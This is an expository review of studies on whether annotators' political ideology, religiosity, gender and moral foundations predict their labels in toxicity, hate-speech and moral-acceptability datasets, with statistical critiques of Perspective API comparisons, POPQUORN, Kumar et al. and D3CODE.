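In their second study, Sap and colleagues imitated the usual way of building a toxicity dataset. They took 571 posts from existing collections and had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rate each one. The 173 workers produced 3,171 usable ratings, about 18 each. To keep the task short, the team reduced every attitude scale to a single question. The analysis used a random intercept for each worker, so it does not treat one person's labels as independent.

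Most of the effects for anti-Black posts weakened. Annotators with more racist beliefs still tended to rate these posts as less offensive and less racist, but the coefficients were only −0.13 and −0.19, respectively. Political ideology was no longer significantly associated with either rating.

The change in method would produce much of this drop even if workers behaved the same way. The first study correlated attitudes with averages over five posts, and the second modelled single ratings. In the invented dataset with five shared items per worker, a correlation of 0.37 with workers' averages shrinks to 0.18 with their individual labels. The same halving would take −0.57 to about −0.28. A single question also measures an attitude less reliably than a full scale, which weakens its correlation with anything else. The second study also had fewer workers and only 113 anti-Black posts, so an effect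 of politics had to be fairly large to reach significance, and the null result is compatible with a modest one.

The posts had also changed, and some of the anti-Black ones now contained swearing or slurs. Liberals and conservatives may both call a post racist if it uses an unmistakable slur, but they are more likely to disagree about a complaint about white history month.

The political effect was reversed for posts in AAE, which conservatives rated as more offensive (β = 0.14) and more racist (β = 0.21). These effects were larger than in the first study, which found no significant link with offensiveness and only a borderline one with racism. Sap and colleagues suggest that some annotators recognise the dialect as Black and regard any allusion to race as racist.

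That may be right, but the second study can't separate dialect from vocabulary. Its AAE posts could include swearwords and slurs, which the first study excluded. Some contained a form of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility, and on those posts the gap between conservatives and liberals was far larger (β = 0.47 for racism). Conservatives who object to that word in any context will rate such posts as more racist, whatever they think of the dialect. In the first study, where annotators had only dialect to react to, politics had very little effect. There is reasonably good evidence that conservatives rate AAE posts more harshly as they occur in toxicity datasets, but only weak evidence that they penalise AAE itself. In either case, a model trained on the labels would learn to rate these posts more harshly.

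### Whose ratings does Perspective API match?

Sap and colleagues then ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores texts for toxicity. They divided the workers into those above and below the average on each attitude. They reasoned that if the system's scores followed one group's ratings more closely, the system might reflect that group's point of view.

For anti-Black posts, the system's scores correlated 0.29 with the racism ratings of workers high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of workers low in them, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the scores matched the racism ratings of language purists and traditionalists more closely than those of other workers. Splitting the workers by political leaning made almost no difference, apart from a borderline result for posts with slurs and similar words, where the scores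 were slightly closer to liberals' ratings.

Sap and colleagues' correlations don't establish their inference that Perspective API underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts in the way that people with racist beliefs do. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so doubling all the system's scores wouldn't change it. Another possible explanation for the correlations is that workers who reject racist beliefs give nearly every anti-Black post the top rating, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study, which seems fair.

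### Do people of the same party agree with each other?

Two groups can differ on average even when the members of each group disagree among themselves. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, examined how much Democrats, Republicans and Independents each agree among themselves about what is offensive. Party affiliation is not the same as a position on a liberal-conservative scale, but Democrats are mostly liberal and Republicans mostly conservative.

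Their main dataset contains 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The second is a sample of 5,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan with toxicity ratings. For each party, they measured agreement among its members with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They also calculated a matching figure for agreement between that party's members and everyone else.

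| Party | News comments: with own party | News comments: with others | Social media: with own party | Social media: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Annotators disagreed about as often within a party as across party lines, which suggests that party is not a major source of disagreement. Democrats and Independents agreed with their own group only slightly more than with outsiders, and Republicans agreed with outsiders at least as much as with other Republicans. Agreement was low in all of these comparisons.

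This is compatible with Sap and colleagues' results. They chose posts about race and swearing because they expected politics to matter there, whereas the comments in these two datasets cover many topics, so opposite political differences can cancel out. There can also be a modest gap between the parties on some comments and a lot of disagreement within each party. That gap may still matter for a dataset's labels, which Andreu Casas and Williams examine in a labelling study.

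People also don't always take offense on behalf of their own side. One comment joked that officials would soon count abortions as Covid deaths, and ended with a curse at the Democrats. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, as did 78% of Republicans but only 66% of Democrats. Pandita and colleagues picked this example, and only a handful of people from each party rated it, so it shows only that such cases exist.

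Careless work, rather than political differences, could explain Republicans' low agreement on the social media comments. The researchers tried removing workers with very low quality scores, who in that dataset were 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents. But the score is higher for workers who agree with others, so conscientious people with unusual opinions also get lower scores.

### Can one side predict what offends the other?

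Weerasooriya and colleagues, who introduced the YouTube dataset in a 2023 paper, asked workers to rate each comment for themselves and then to predict how people with other political views would rate it. The predictions form a second set of labels, which they called vicarious offence. If Democrats could predict Republicans' ratings accurately, a team that struggled to recruit Republicans could use Democrats' predictions instead.

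Pandita and colleagues compared the predictions with ratings from members of the party being predicted. Democrats did worst, with an agreement of 0.13 between their predictions for Republicans and Republicans' own ratings. Republicans reached 0.14 for Democrats, and independents reached 0.16 for Republicans and 0.18 for Democrats.

When everyone gave their own opinion, Republicans and non-Republicans agreed at 0.15. Democrats who tried to predict Republicans' ratings therefore came no closer to them than non-Republicans did by answering for themselves. The comparison is rough because the 0.15 includes Independents, whose own opinions are closer to everybody's.

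Republicans were also more consistent with each other when they predicted Democrats' ratings (0.16) than when they gave their own (0.14). A shared stereotype would produce this pattern, since people can agree on what offends the other side and still be wrong. A team that used such predictions in place of real Republicans or Democrats would get labels that are more consistent than the missing group's own but represent that group poorly. Independents are somewhat better substitutes, but still poor ones, with agreement below 0.2.

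## Do religious annotators label differently from non-religious ones?

Religiosity correlates with the same three binding foundations as conservatism, and its link with purity is stronger. *Religious moral righteousness over care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2021) combined 45 studies, most of them American, in which people reported how religious they were and how much they endorsed each moral foundation. A positive correlation in the table means that people who are more religious endorse the foundation more.

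| Foundation | United States (37,476 people) | Other Western countries (3,054 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Fairness | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Authority | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Part of the correlation between purity and religiosity comes from the survey itself, which measures purity partly by asking how much it matters whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* points out that an atheist who cares about purity can't show it by answering that question. Saroglou and Craninx cite Belgian studies by Deak and Saroglou in which purity correlated 0.45 with religiosity when the survey included the question and still correlated 0.32 when it did not.

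These figures suggest that religiosity should affect labels slightly more than ideology. If endorsement of purity correlates 0.3 with how wrong people think it was for the wedding guest to stay seated, and religiosity works only through purity, then religiosity would correlate 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.17, with the ratings. It would then explain 2.7% of their variance, compared with 1.4% in the same calculation for ideology and authority.

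### When a rule conflicts with kindness

Moral dilemmas resemble annotation more than surveys of values do, because people judge particular acts. Saroglou and Craninx reviewed 27 studies of whether religious people judge more by rules and less by consequences. Religious participants were more likely to reject killing one person to save several, and more likely to follow a rule even when breaking it would help someone, for example when a lie would spare a dying acquaintance.

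In one study the review lists, 8,900 Americans judged 145 norm-breaking acts, and the religious participants' judgements followed rules more closely. In another, 192 Americans judged two harmless transgressions, and the religious participants were less permissive. The list gives the direction of each result but no effect sizes, so the link could be weak even though the findings agree.

The effect may also depend on the stakes. Among 177 Belgians, religiosity predicted following the rule only when doing so would not severely harm anyone. Datasets of everyday morality consist largely of low-stakes cases, such as white lies and broken promises. Religious annotators should differ most from others on these cases if Americans behave like the Belgians, which is uncertain because Belgium is much more secular.

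### Is it religion or politics?

Religious Americans tend to be conservative, so any of these links could reflect political differences. In one study reported in *The amoral atheist?*, religiosity explained 22% of the variance in endorsement of the binding foundations after controlling for people's wish to look good, and 11% after also controlling for political orientation. *Religiosity and Group-Binding Moral Concerns* reports two studies in which religiosity predicted all three binding foundations among people with similar politics. Saroglou and Craninx list a study of 164 people in which religiosity predicted rule-based reasoning about dilemmas beyond what political conservatism predicted.

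So the links survive, perhaps at half strength. But half strength does not mean that half of the original link was "really" political. A regression with two predictors shows why. Measure everything in standard deviations and write:

purity score = b₁ × religiosity + b₂ × conservatism + residual

Let b₁ and b₂ be the coefficients for religiosity and conservatism when a regression includes both, and let r be the correlation between the two traits. If a researcher leaves religiosity out, the coefficient for conservatism becomes b₂ + r × b₁. It then includes part of religiosity's coefficient, and that part is larger when the two traits are more strongly correlated.

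*Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* reports that, in one sample, purity correlated 0.571 with religiosity and 0.385 with conservatism. If the two traits correlated 0.4 with each other, then b₁ + 0.4 × b₂ = 0.571 and b₂ + 0.4 × b₁ = 0.385. Solving these equations gives the last row of this table.

| Traits in the model | Coefficient for religiosity | Coefficient for conservatism | Variance explained |
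|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.57 | – | 33% |
| Conservatism | – | 0.39 | 15% |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.19 | 36% |

Conservatism explains 15% of the variance alone but adds only 3 percentage points to what religiosity explains. The other 12 points are shared, so they count toward either trait when it is the only one in the model. These results depend on the assumed correlation between the two traits. If it were 0.67, conservatism would add nothing.

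Statistics can't determine whether religion or politics accounts for the differences in labels that both predict. Perhaps a religious upbringing makes people conservative, in which case controlling for politics removes some of religion's real influence. Or perhaps liberals leave their churches and conservatives stay, in which case the control correctly removes an effect of politics.

### What 17,280 workers called toxic

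The main evidence on labels concerns toxicity. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five workers rated each of the 107,620 comments. Workers answered "How toxic do you personally find this comment?" on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers chose many comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot, so there was plenty of disagreement that raters' traits might explain.

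After the rating task, workers answered the question "How important is religion in your life?" Religion was not important to 32% of them, not too important to 12%, somewhat important to 23% and very important to 31%. In a separate question, they reported whether they were liberal, conservative or independent.

Kumar and colleagues then modelled the odds that a worker would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic (the probability that they would divided by the probability that they wouldn't). The odds for workers for whom religion was not too important were 1.22 times those for workers for whom it was not important. They were 1.57 times as high if religion was somewhat important and 1.84 times as high if it was very important. No other trait or opinion in the model had a larger effect. If a worker in the least religious group flagged five of 20 comments, an otherwise similar worker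 in the most religious group would flag between seven and eight.

The comparison controls for gender, age, race, education, politics, parenthood, LGBTQ+ identity, experience of online abuse, and opinions about technology and about who should deal with toxic comments. Religion may influence some of those opinions, so the model could understate religion's total effect.

The difference is also far too large to be due to chance. The model has no random intercept for each worker, as Maurer and colleagues note, so its standard errors may be too small. But the coefficient for "very important" is 30 times its standard error, and it would still be more than eight times if the standard error were increased 3.6-fold, the correction POPQUORN needed for gender.

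Religious importance accounts for only about 2% of the variance in labels, with the residual variance set at the conventional 3.29. In a reanalysis of part of the data by Maurer and colleagues, it mattered only in combination with another of the workers' answers.

Among equally religious workers, politics had almost no effect. Conservatives' odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.02 times liberals' odds, which was not a significant difference, and independents' odds were 0.90 times liberals' odds. By the formula above, leaving religion out would shift some of its coefficient to conservatism, so a study that measured only politics would probably have reported that conservatives flag more comments.

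The survey questions also made religion more likely than politics to show up as a predictor. Workers had four ordered answers on religion but only three broad categories for politics, and "independent" isn't a midpoint between the other two. When two traits overlap, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured better. Political differences could also have cancelled out if they ran in opposite directions on different comments.

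### Stricter about what?

Moral foundations theory implies that religious workers will be stricter mainly about swearing and sex. Workers who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked their reasons, and Kumar and colleagues modelled each reason separately. The table compares workers for whom religion was very important with those for whom it was not, and conservatives with liberals. A value of 1 means no difference.

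| Reason ticked | Odds ratio, religion very important | Odds ratio, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1.88 | 1.09 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.67 | 0.95 |
| Profanity | 1.60 | 1.04 |
| Insult | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| Identity attack | 1.31 | 0.99 |

The result for profanity fits the theory, but the result for threats doesn't, because threats are a matter of harm and religiosity hardly correlates with care. Religious workers were more likely to tick every box, which looks more like general strictness than a special concern with purity.

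The link between religious importance and toxicity labels could also come from a habit of saying yes. People who say yes to most questions would tend to call religion very important, find comments toxic and tick several reasons. Another result hints at this habit. Workers who thought technology has a very positive effect on society flagged more comments than neutral workers (1.14), and those who thought its effect very negative flagged fewer (0.80). Kumar and colleagues suggest that technology's admirers may feel more obliged to report toxic comments. That is possible, but yes-saying explains the pattern at least as well. An attentive yes-sayer would also pass their attention check, which asked workers to recall the word "toxic". The link itself is solid, but it is less certain that it reflects moral strictness.

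Even a solid link between religiosity and labels is of limited use for predicting one person's reactions. Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective API score that best separated the comments workers wanted to see from the rest. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37% of the time. Setting separate cut-offs according to how important religion was to workers raised this to 41% at best, and setting them by politics left it at 37%. A personal cut-off for each worker averaged 68%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers tuned each cut-off on the same few comments they tested it on.

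In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict individual annotators' decisions, using labels from 5,002 of the annotators in Kumar and colleagues' study. Adding an annotator's gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve a model that had already learned from that annotator's other labels. They did not test religious importance, the strongest predictor in Kumar and colleagues' regression.

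### Christians, Muslims and Hindus from 87 countries

Santy and colleagues offer some evidence on both moral acceptability and hate speech, though they group annotators by religious affiliation. Their volunteers rated 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101 and 300 posts from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. For each affiliation, the researchers averaged the ratings of each item and correlated the averages with each dataset's original labels. The number of ratings is in brackets.

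| Affiliation | Social acceptability | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 0.73 (1,969) | 0.56 (1,080) |
| Jewish | 0.66 (204) | 0.64 (144) |
| Hindu | 0.65 (201) | 0.63 (109) |
| Buddhist | 0.64 (189) | 0.48 (69) |
| Muslim | 0.63 (319) | 0.42 (89) |
| Spiritual | 0.61 (88) | 0.35 (13) |

The dataset's social acceptability labels match Christians' ratings best, but Christians also supplied by far the most ratings. Their averages combine between six and seven ratings per situation, while the Hindu averages combine fewer than one. Averages of more ratings contain less noise and so correlate better with the dataset's labels, which could account for the whole gap. On hate speech, Jewish and Hindu volunteers came closest to the original labels, but they gave so few ratings that this may be chance.

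The volunteers came from 87 countries, so a difference between Muslims and Christians partly reflects where they come from and can't be generalized to Muslim and Christian workers in the United States. The correlations also measure agreement with a dataset, so they don't show which group judges more harshly.

Religious affiliation would be a weak substitute for commitment even within one country. In Kumar and colleagues' data, the odds ratio relative to workers for whom religion was not important was 1.22 for those who found it "not too important" and 1.84 for those who found it "very important". If a dataset's Christians were split equally among the three upper categories, treating them as one group would give an odds ratio of about 1.5 and leave the differences among them in the residual.

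Religious commitment also takes different forms. In the studies that Saroglou and Craninx combined, religious fundamentalism correlated 0.62 with purity and not at all with care. Spirituality correlated 0.37 with purity and 0.30 with care, though only three studies measured it. *The relationship between individual differences in religion, religious primes* covers 21 dimensions of religiousness and reports that the more conservative ones, such as attendance at services, were associated with the binding foundations. Two workers who both call religion very important may therefore label quite differently.

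### Few datasets ask about religion

Most researchers can't check this in their own data because they never asked annotators about religion. Maurer and colleagues chose four large datasets of harmful language because they include information about the annotators, but only Kumar and colleagues' dataset records how important religion is to each worker. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus records religious affiliation, and POPQUORN and the multi-country toxicity dataset D3CODE record neither. None of the four contains labels of moral acceptability, where the psychological evidence gives most reason to expect an effect. POPQUORN records politics but not religion, so if its conservative workers labeled differently, nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to religion.

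## Do women and men label differently?

Teams that record anything about their annotators usually record gender, so more studies can test whether gender affects labels than whether religion does. Research on moral psychology gives less reason to expect a large effect of gender, at least from differences in general moral values.

### Women's and men's scores on the moral foundations

*Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) found in two international samples that women were consistently more concerned than men about care, fairness and purity. Three quarters of the larger sample, which came from YourMorals.org, was American. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) analysed the MFQ-2 answers of 830 Americans on Prolific, half of them women.

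In the table, a positive number means women score higher. The last column gives the coefficients for the American sample, converted to Cohen's d. Zakharin and Bates list the earlier figures without naming the unit, which is probably also d.

| Foundation | YourMorals (348,660 people) | Second international sample (11,969) | Americans on Prolific (830) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
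| Fairness (equality in the MFQ-2) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Proportionality | – | – | −0.28 |
| Loyalty | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Authority | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The last column is the best guide to annotators, since many of them come from Prolific. Women no longer score higher than men on purity in that column. Zakharin and Bates suggest that the older questionnaire had picked up women's greater sensitivity to disgust, which the MFQ-2 no longer covers. The gap on care may be an underestimate, because many people scored near the top of the scale (Americans averaged 4.05 out of 5).

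Even the largest of these gaps implies a very small effect on labels. The gap on care, a d of 0.35, is equivalent to a correlation of 0.17 between gender and care. If care correlates 0.3 with ratings of an unkind act, as assumed for the other foundations, gender would correlate 0.05 with those ratings. It would then explain about 0.3% of their variance, compared with 1.4% for ideology and 2.7% for religiosity.

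### Aversion to harm in moral dilemmas

The gap between women and men is larger in moral dilemmas. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants. Men accepted harmful acts that would lead to a better outcome, such as killing one person to save several, more readily than women did (d = 0.52).

Someone who rejects the killing may have a strong aversion to harm, or may just give little weight to the lives it would save. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues describe a method for separating these, called process dissociation. People judge two kinds of dilemma. In one, the harm does more good than bad, so aversion to harm and the weighing of outcomes favour opposite answers. In the other, the harm does too little good to justify it, and both favour rejection. The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's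 answer with probability U, and that otherwise the person rejects the harm out of aversion with probability D:

rejection rate when the harm does too little good = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection rate when the harm does more good than bad = (1 − U) × D

U is the rate at which a person rejects harms that do too little good, minus the rate at which they reject harms that do more good than bad. D is the second rate divided by 1 − U. Suppose a woman rejects 90% of the first kind of harm and 60% of the second, while a man rejects 75% and 45%. U is 0.3 for both, so they give outcomes the same weight. D is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for her and 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 for him, so she has the stronger aversion to harm.

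Friesdorf and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with women showing a clearly stronger aversion to harm (d = 0.57) and men giving only slightly more weight to outcomes (d = 0.10). They attributed the gap to emotional reactions to harm, which fits the theory in Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments*. But the method counts rejections and doesn't measure emotion. A person who believes in a strict rule against harm, or who hesitates to approve of anything drastic, would also get a high harm-aversion score (D).

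A d of 0.52 means that gender accounts for about 6% of the variance in people's overall scores and less of the variance in single answers. It is also a poor guide to gender differences in everyday moral datasets, which rarely include dilemmas about killing one person to save five.

The gap also varies by country. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports a d of 0.49 in a Western sample and 0.24 in a Russian one. Women in the two samples judged alike, but Western men accepted more harm than Russian men. Atari and colleagues likewise found larger sex differences in individualist and gender-equal societies. A study that pools annotators from many countries could therefore understate the gap among Americans.

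Rating short episodes is closer to annotation than responding to dilemmas is. In *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, about 60 people rated episodes from various moral categories. Women rated episodes about harm more negatively than men did (d = 0.71), and most other categories showed no clear gender difference. However, women also rated positive episodes more positively (d = 1.33), so they may have used more of the scale instead of judging harm more severely. The study made many such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

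### Offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN

POPQUORN contains the clearest null result on offensiveness, from 13,036 ratings by 262 American workers. Women rated comments 0.022 points lower than men did on a five-point scale, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.29). Pei and Jurgens recruited a sample that matched the US population on sex, age and race, and chose many borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to affect those ratings most.

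This model did not include a separate intercept for each worker. Maurer and colleagues added one and obtained a standard error of 0.072. With that standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from women rating about 0.16 points lower than men to about 0.12 points higher. This excludes a large general difference, but not a small one.

Non-binary workers rated comments 0.235 points lower than men, a difference that appears highly significant. Pei and Jurgens don't report how many non-binary workers took part. Judging from the published standard errors, these workers probably gave about 350 ratings, which would be seven or eight people if each rated 50 comments. If the correction for repeated ratings is as large as it was for women, the standard error rises from 0.060 to about 0.22, nearly the size of the effect. The result mostly reflects how those few people used the scale, so it can't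 support a claim about non-binary annotators in general.

Some other groups in the original model had larger coefficients than women. Workers aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest workers, and Hispanic workers rated them 0.41 points lower than Asian workers. Education made no significant difference. After Maurer and colleagues' correction, none of the traits had a significant effect.

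In another part of the dataset, 506 workers rated how polite emails were, and women's ratings were 0.042 points lower than men's (p = 0.002). Politeness is not a moral label, and the analysis has the same flaw. If the standard error of 0.014 is also too small by a factor of 3.6, the true standard error is about 0.050, which is larger than the difference between women and men.

### Four tasks without moral content

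In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used a test that avoids this flaw. They measured the difference between women's and men's answers, then shuffled the genders among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often a random split produced a larger difference. They kept each annotator's labels together, so the test did not treat those labels as independent.

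They had little choice of data, because most of the 16 research teams who replied to their enquiries had never collected annotators' demographics. None of the four tasks they used involves moral labels.

| Task | Men | Women | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions and overall tone of headlines | 3 | 3 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Similarity of two words | 196 | 157 | 0.053 |
| Relatedness of two words | 196 | 157 | 0.79 |
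| Sentiment of posts about age | 736 | 744 | 0.021 |
| Whether a writer believes a statement | 282 | 211 | 0.76 |

Only the sentiment task showed a significant difference. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", and women more often chose neutral or one of the extremes. This result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because Biester and colleagues looked at charts of the answers before choosing which difference to test, as they did for every task except the headlines. A difference picked because it stands out tends to look significant.

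The headline results are weak evidence of no difference, because the test could hardly have detected a gender effect. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the split between women and men produced the largest gap of the ten, there would be a one in ten chance of that happening by luck.

Biester and colleagues also checked whether annotators agreed more with others of their own gender. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in agreement on any task.

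### Do the differences appear when the text is about women?

Biester and colleagues note that the earlier studies that found effects of annotators' identities often dealt with racism, hate speech and toxicity, where some annotators belong to the group under attack. If belonging to that group matters, women and men should disagree most over texts about women. Some examples fit this prediction, such as the split over "telling a woman what to do" that Santy and colleagues reported. Pei and Jurgens also cite Breitfeller and colleagues (2019), who needed to model the gap between women's and men's ratings to identify gender-based microaggressions, which are subtle slights against people because of their gender.

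In *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* (Wojatzki et al., 2018), 40 women and 40 men judged how hateful 400 German assertions about women were and whether they agreed with them. Women and men judged the extreme cases consistently, but one would expect the least disagreement there, since almost anybody can recognise a violently misogynistic statement as hateful. They could still differ on milder assertions.

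People's own opinions were strongly related to their hate speech labels. Assertions counted as hateful only if few people agreed with them. This makes sense, because a man or woman who believes that women are worse at leading will probably regard that claim as an opinion, not as hate.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed labels of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. After exclusions, 347 annotators had labelled Spanish tweets and 302 had labelled English ones. In a regression that treated all labels as independent, women were significantly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist. The effect was no longer significant once the model included intercepts for tweets and annotators. Women's odds of calling a tweet sexist were about 1.06 times men's, a tiny difference compared with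 those between individual annotators.

Mohammadi and colleagues add that the majority label among women matched the majority label among men 74% of the time, and they take this as a sign of consistency. The figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, because two groups of three people drawn at random from the same population would also disagree sometimes. On a tweet that 60% of that population considers sexist, their majorities would match 54% of the time.

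The sample also came from 45 countries, so the effect could be small on average but larger within the United States. Only about a quarter of the people who labelled English tweets lived in English-speaking countries. Some may have missed insinuations that a native speaker would catch, which would make a gender difference harder to detect.

A sexism label may also leave less room for personal reactions than an offensiveness rating does. *Subjective Isms?* (2024), a position paper on hate and offence, points out that the European Institute for Gender Equality defines sexism by the presence of a gendered stereotype, regardless of how offensive anyone finds it. Two annotators who follow such a definition can agree that a joke about women drivers is sexist, even if only one of them is offended by it.

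Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label possible misogynistic hate speech in tweets sent to public figures. The workers also completed a 22-question survey of sexist attitudes. These attitudes, political inclination, moral integrity and personality significantly affected how much the workers tagged as hate speech and how well they agreed with experts. Their summary does not list gender as an influence.

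### Content, sample size and attitudes

The subject of the texts can't fully explain the mixed results. Wojatzki's and Mohammadi's studies both used texts about women or sexism, and neither established a clear gap between women's and men's labels. Sap and colleagues, however, found a gender difference of d = 0.32 on anti-Black posts, which don't target either gender. But none of these studies compares how the same annotators label texts about women and other texts, which would be the proper test.

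Small samples also explain some of the disagreement between studies. With 40 women and 40 men, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in their average ratings only if the difference is at least 0.63 standard deviations. POPQUORN could reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 points. Moral foundations predict a smaller gap, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. In the invented dataset with 50 shared items per worker, a study would need nearly 500 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies will mostly miss a real effect of this size, and those that do find it will tend to exaggerate it, because only an overestimate reaches significance. Models without annotator intercepts also produce more false positives.

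Attitudes correlated with gender are probably the other main reason. Suppose sexist attitudes correlate at −0.4 with ratings of misogynistic posts, and being a woman correlates at −0.2 with those attitudes. If gender affects ratings only through the attitudes, it would correlate at 0.08 with the ratings and explain 0.6% of their variance, while the attitudes would explain 16%. The results on hate speech against women fit this account, since annotators' opinions about the assertions and their scores for sexist attitudes both predicted their labels.

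The gap between women and men would then vary with the sample's politics. In the meta-analysis that Young discusses, the political gap on care came from men. So the gender gap on care should be wider among conservatives, and it might be very small in a mostly liberal group of workers.

### What an average near zero can hide

If women and men give the same average rating across a varied dataset, and the estimate is precise, neither group is generally stricter about that kind of content, and replacing some of the men with women would hardly change the average label. POPQUORN supports this conclusion for the offensiveness of Reddit comments, within about 0.16 points. These studies provide no comparable result for everyday moral acceptability, although estimates of public agreement in Social Chemistry 101 varied slightly with workers' gender.

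Women and men can disagree about a few texts even when their average ratings are almost the same. Suppose women rate comments about women 0.4 points higher than men do and rate everything else the same. If 5% of a dataset's comments are about women, the average difference is 0.02 points, which is about the size of the difference in POPQUORN. If the same people labelled only comments about women, the average difference would be 0.4 points. An interaction term for gender and topic would reveal this dependence on topic.

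Women and men can also have the same average rating but spread their answers differently, as they seem to have done in the sentiment task. If men split their ratings of a comment evenly between 2 and 4, and women split theirs evenly between 1 and 5, both groups average 3. A team that counts only a 5 as seriously offensive would record half of the women's ratings as serious and none of the men's.

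## Do an annotator's own moral values predict labels better than group membership?

If religiosity affects labels because religious people care more about purity, then an annotator's purity score should predict labels better than religiosity does. Religious and non-religious annotators with the same purity score should also label more alike than the two groups do overall. The same reasoning applies to ideology and gender, and the values associated with them.

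### How mediation works

Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third, called the mediator. Researchers estimate it with two regressions. With everything measured in standard deviations:

purity = a × religiosity + residual

label = c × religiosity + b × purity + residual

The product a × b is the indirect effect of religiosity, which runs through purity, and c is the direct effect. The total effect is their sum. Suppose a is 0.55, b is 0.25, and religiosity correlates 0.20 with how wrong workers think it was for the wedding guest to stay seated. The indirect effect is then about 0.14, or roughly 70% of the total. Purity alone would explain 8% of the variance in ratings, and religiosity alone would explain 4%.

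The calculation produces an estimate even if purity isn't the cause, so the causal reading depends on several assumptions. Nothing else can influence both the purity scores and the labels. A habit of saying yes could raise both, which would make b too large. The values must also come before the labels. Someone who has just called 20 comments offensive may then rate avoiding harm as more important than she would have before. Finally, purity must affect ratings similarly in each group, because a single b would describe neither group if purity raised ratings in one and lowered them in the other.

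Noise in the mediator causes an error in the opposite direction. If 30% of the variance in the purity scores were noise, the same analysis would attribute only 43% of religiosity's effect to purity, and the rest would look like a direct effect. A single survey taken right after labelling can't rule out most of these problems.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, tested for mediation by moral values. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 35 English social media comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half of the comments were likely to divide annotators, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Participants then completed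 the MFQ-2, which scored them from 1 to 5 on each of six moral foundations. Maurer and colleagues split the resulting dataset, D3CODE, in two to see which effects replicated.

On a scale where 0 means "not offensive at all", average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Regions differed somewhat less, but still significantly, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

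Stable differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Davani and colleagues conclude that moral values matter far more than geography. But the 39.5% includes everything that makes one person's ratings consistently higher than another's, so it reflects habits such as using the top of the scale as well as moral values.

To estimate that part, they split each person's score on a foundation into the average for the person's country and the deviation from it. The table shows how much higher ratings were for each additional point.

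| Foundation | Person's deviation from country average | Country average |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.14 (p < 0.001) | 0.27 (p = 0.087) |
| Purity | 0.05 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p = 0.53) |

Within a country, people who care more about harm rate comments as slightly more offensive. If care scores within a country have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, they explain about 0.5% of the variance in ratings. With a standard deviation of 1, they would explain about 1%, compared with 3.6% for countries and regions together. A person's care score would have to rise by 2.8 points, on a scale that spans only four, to shift their ratings by as much as the gap between the Arab countries and the Sinosphere.

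Davani and colleagues also argue that individual values matter more than national ones because only the individual coefficients are significant, but this doesn't follow. For care, the coefficient for a country's average score is larger than the individual one, but it is estimated from 21 countries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.58. For purity, the two coefficients are the same.

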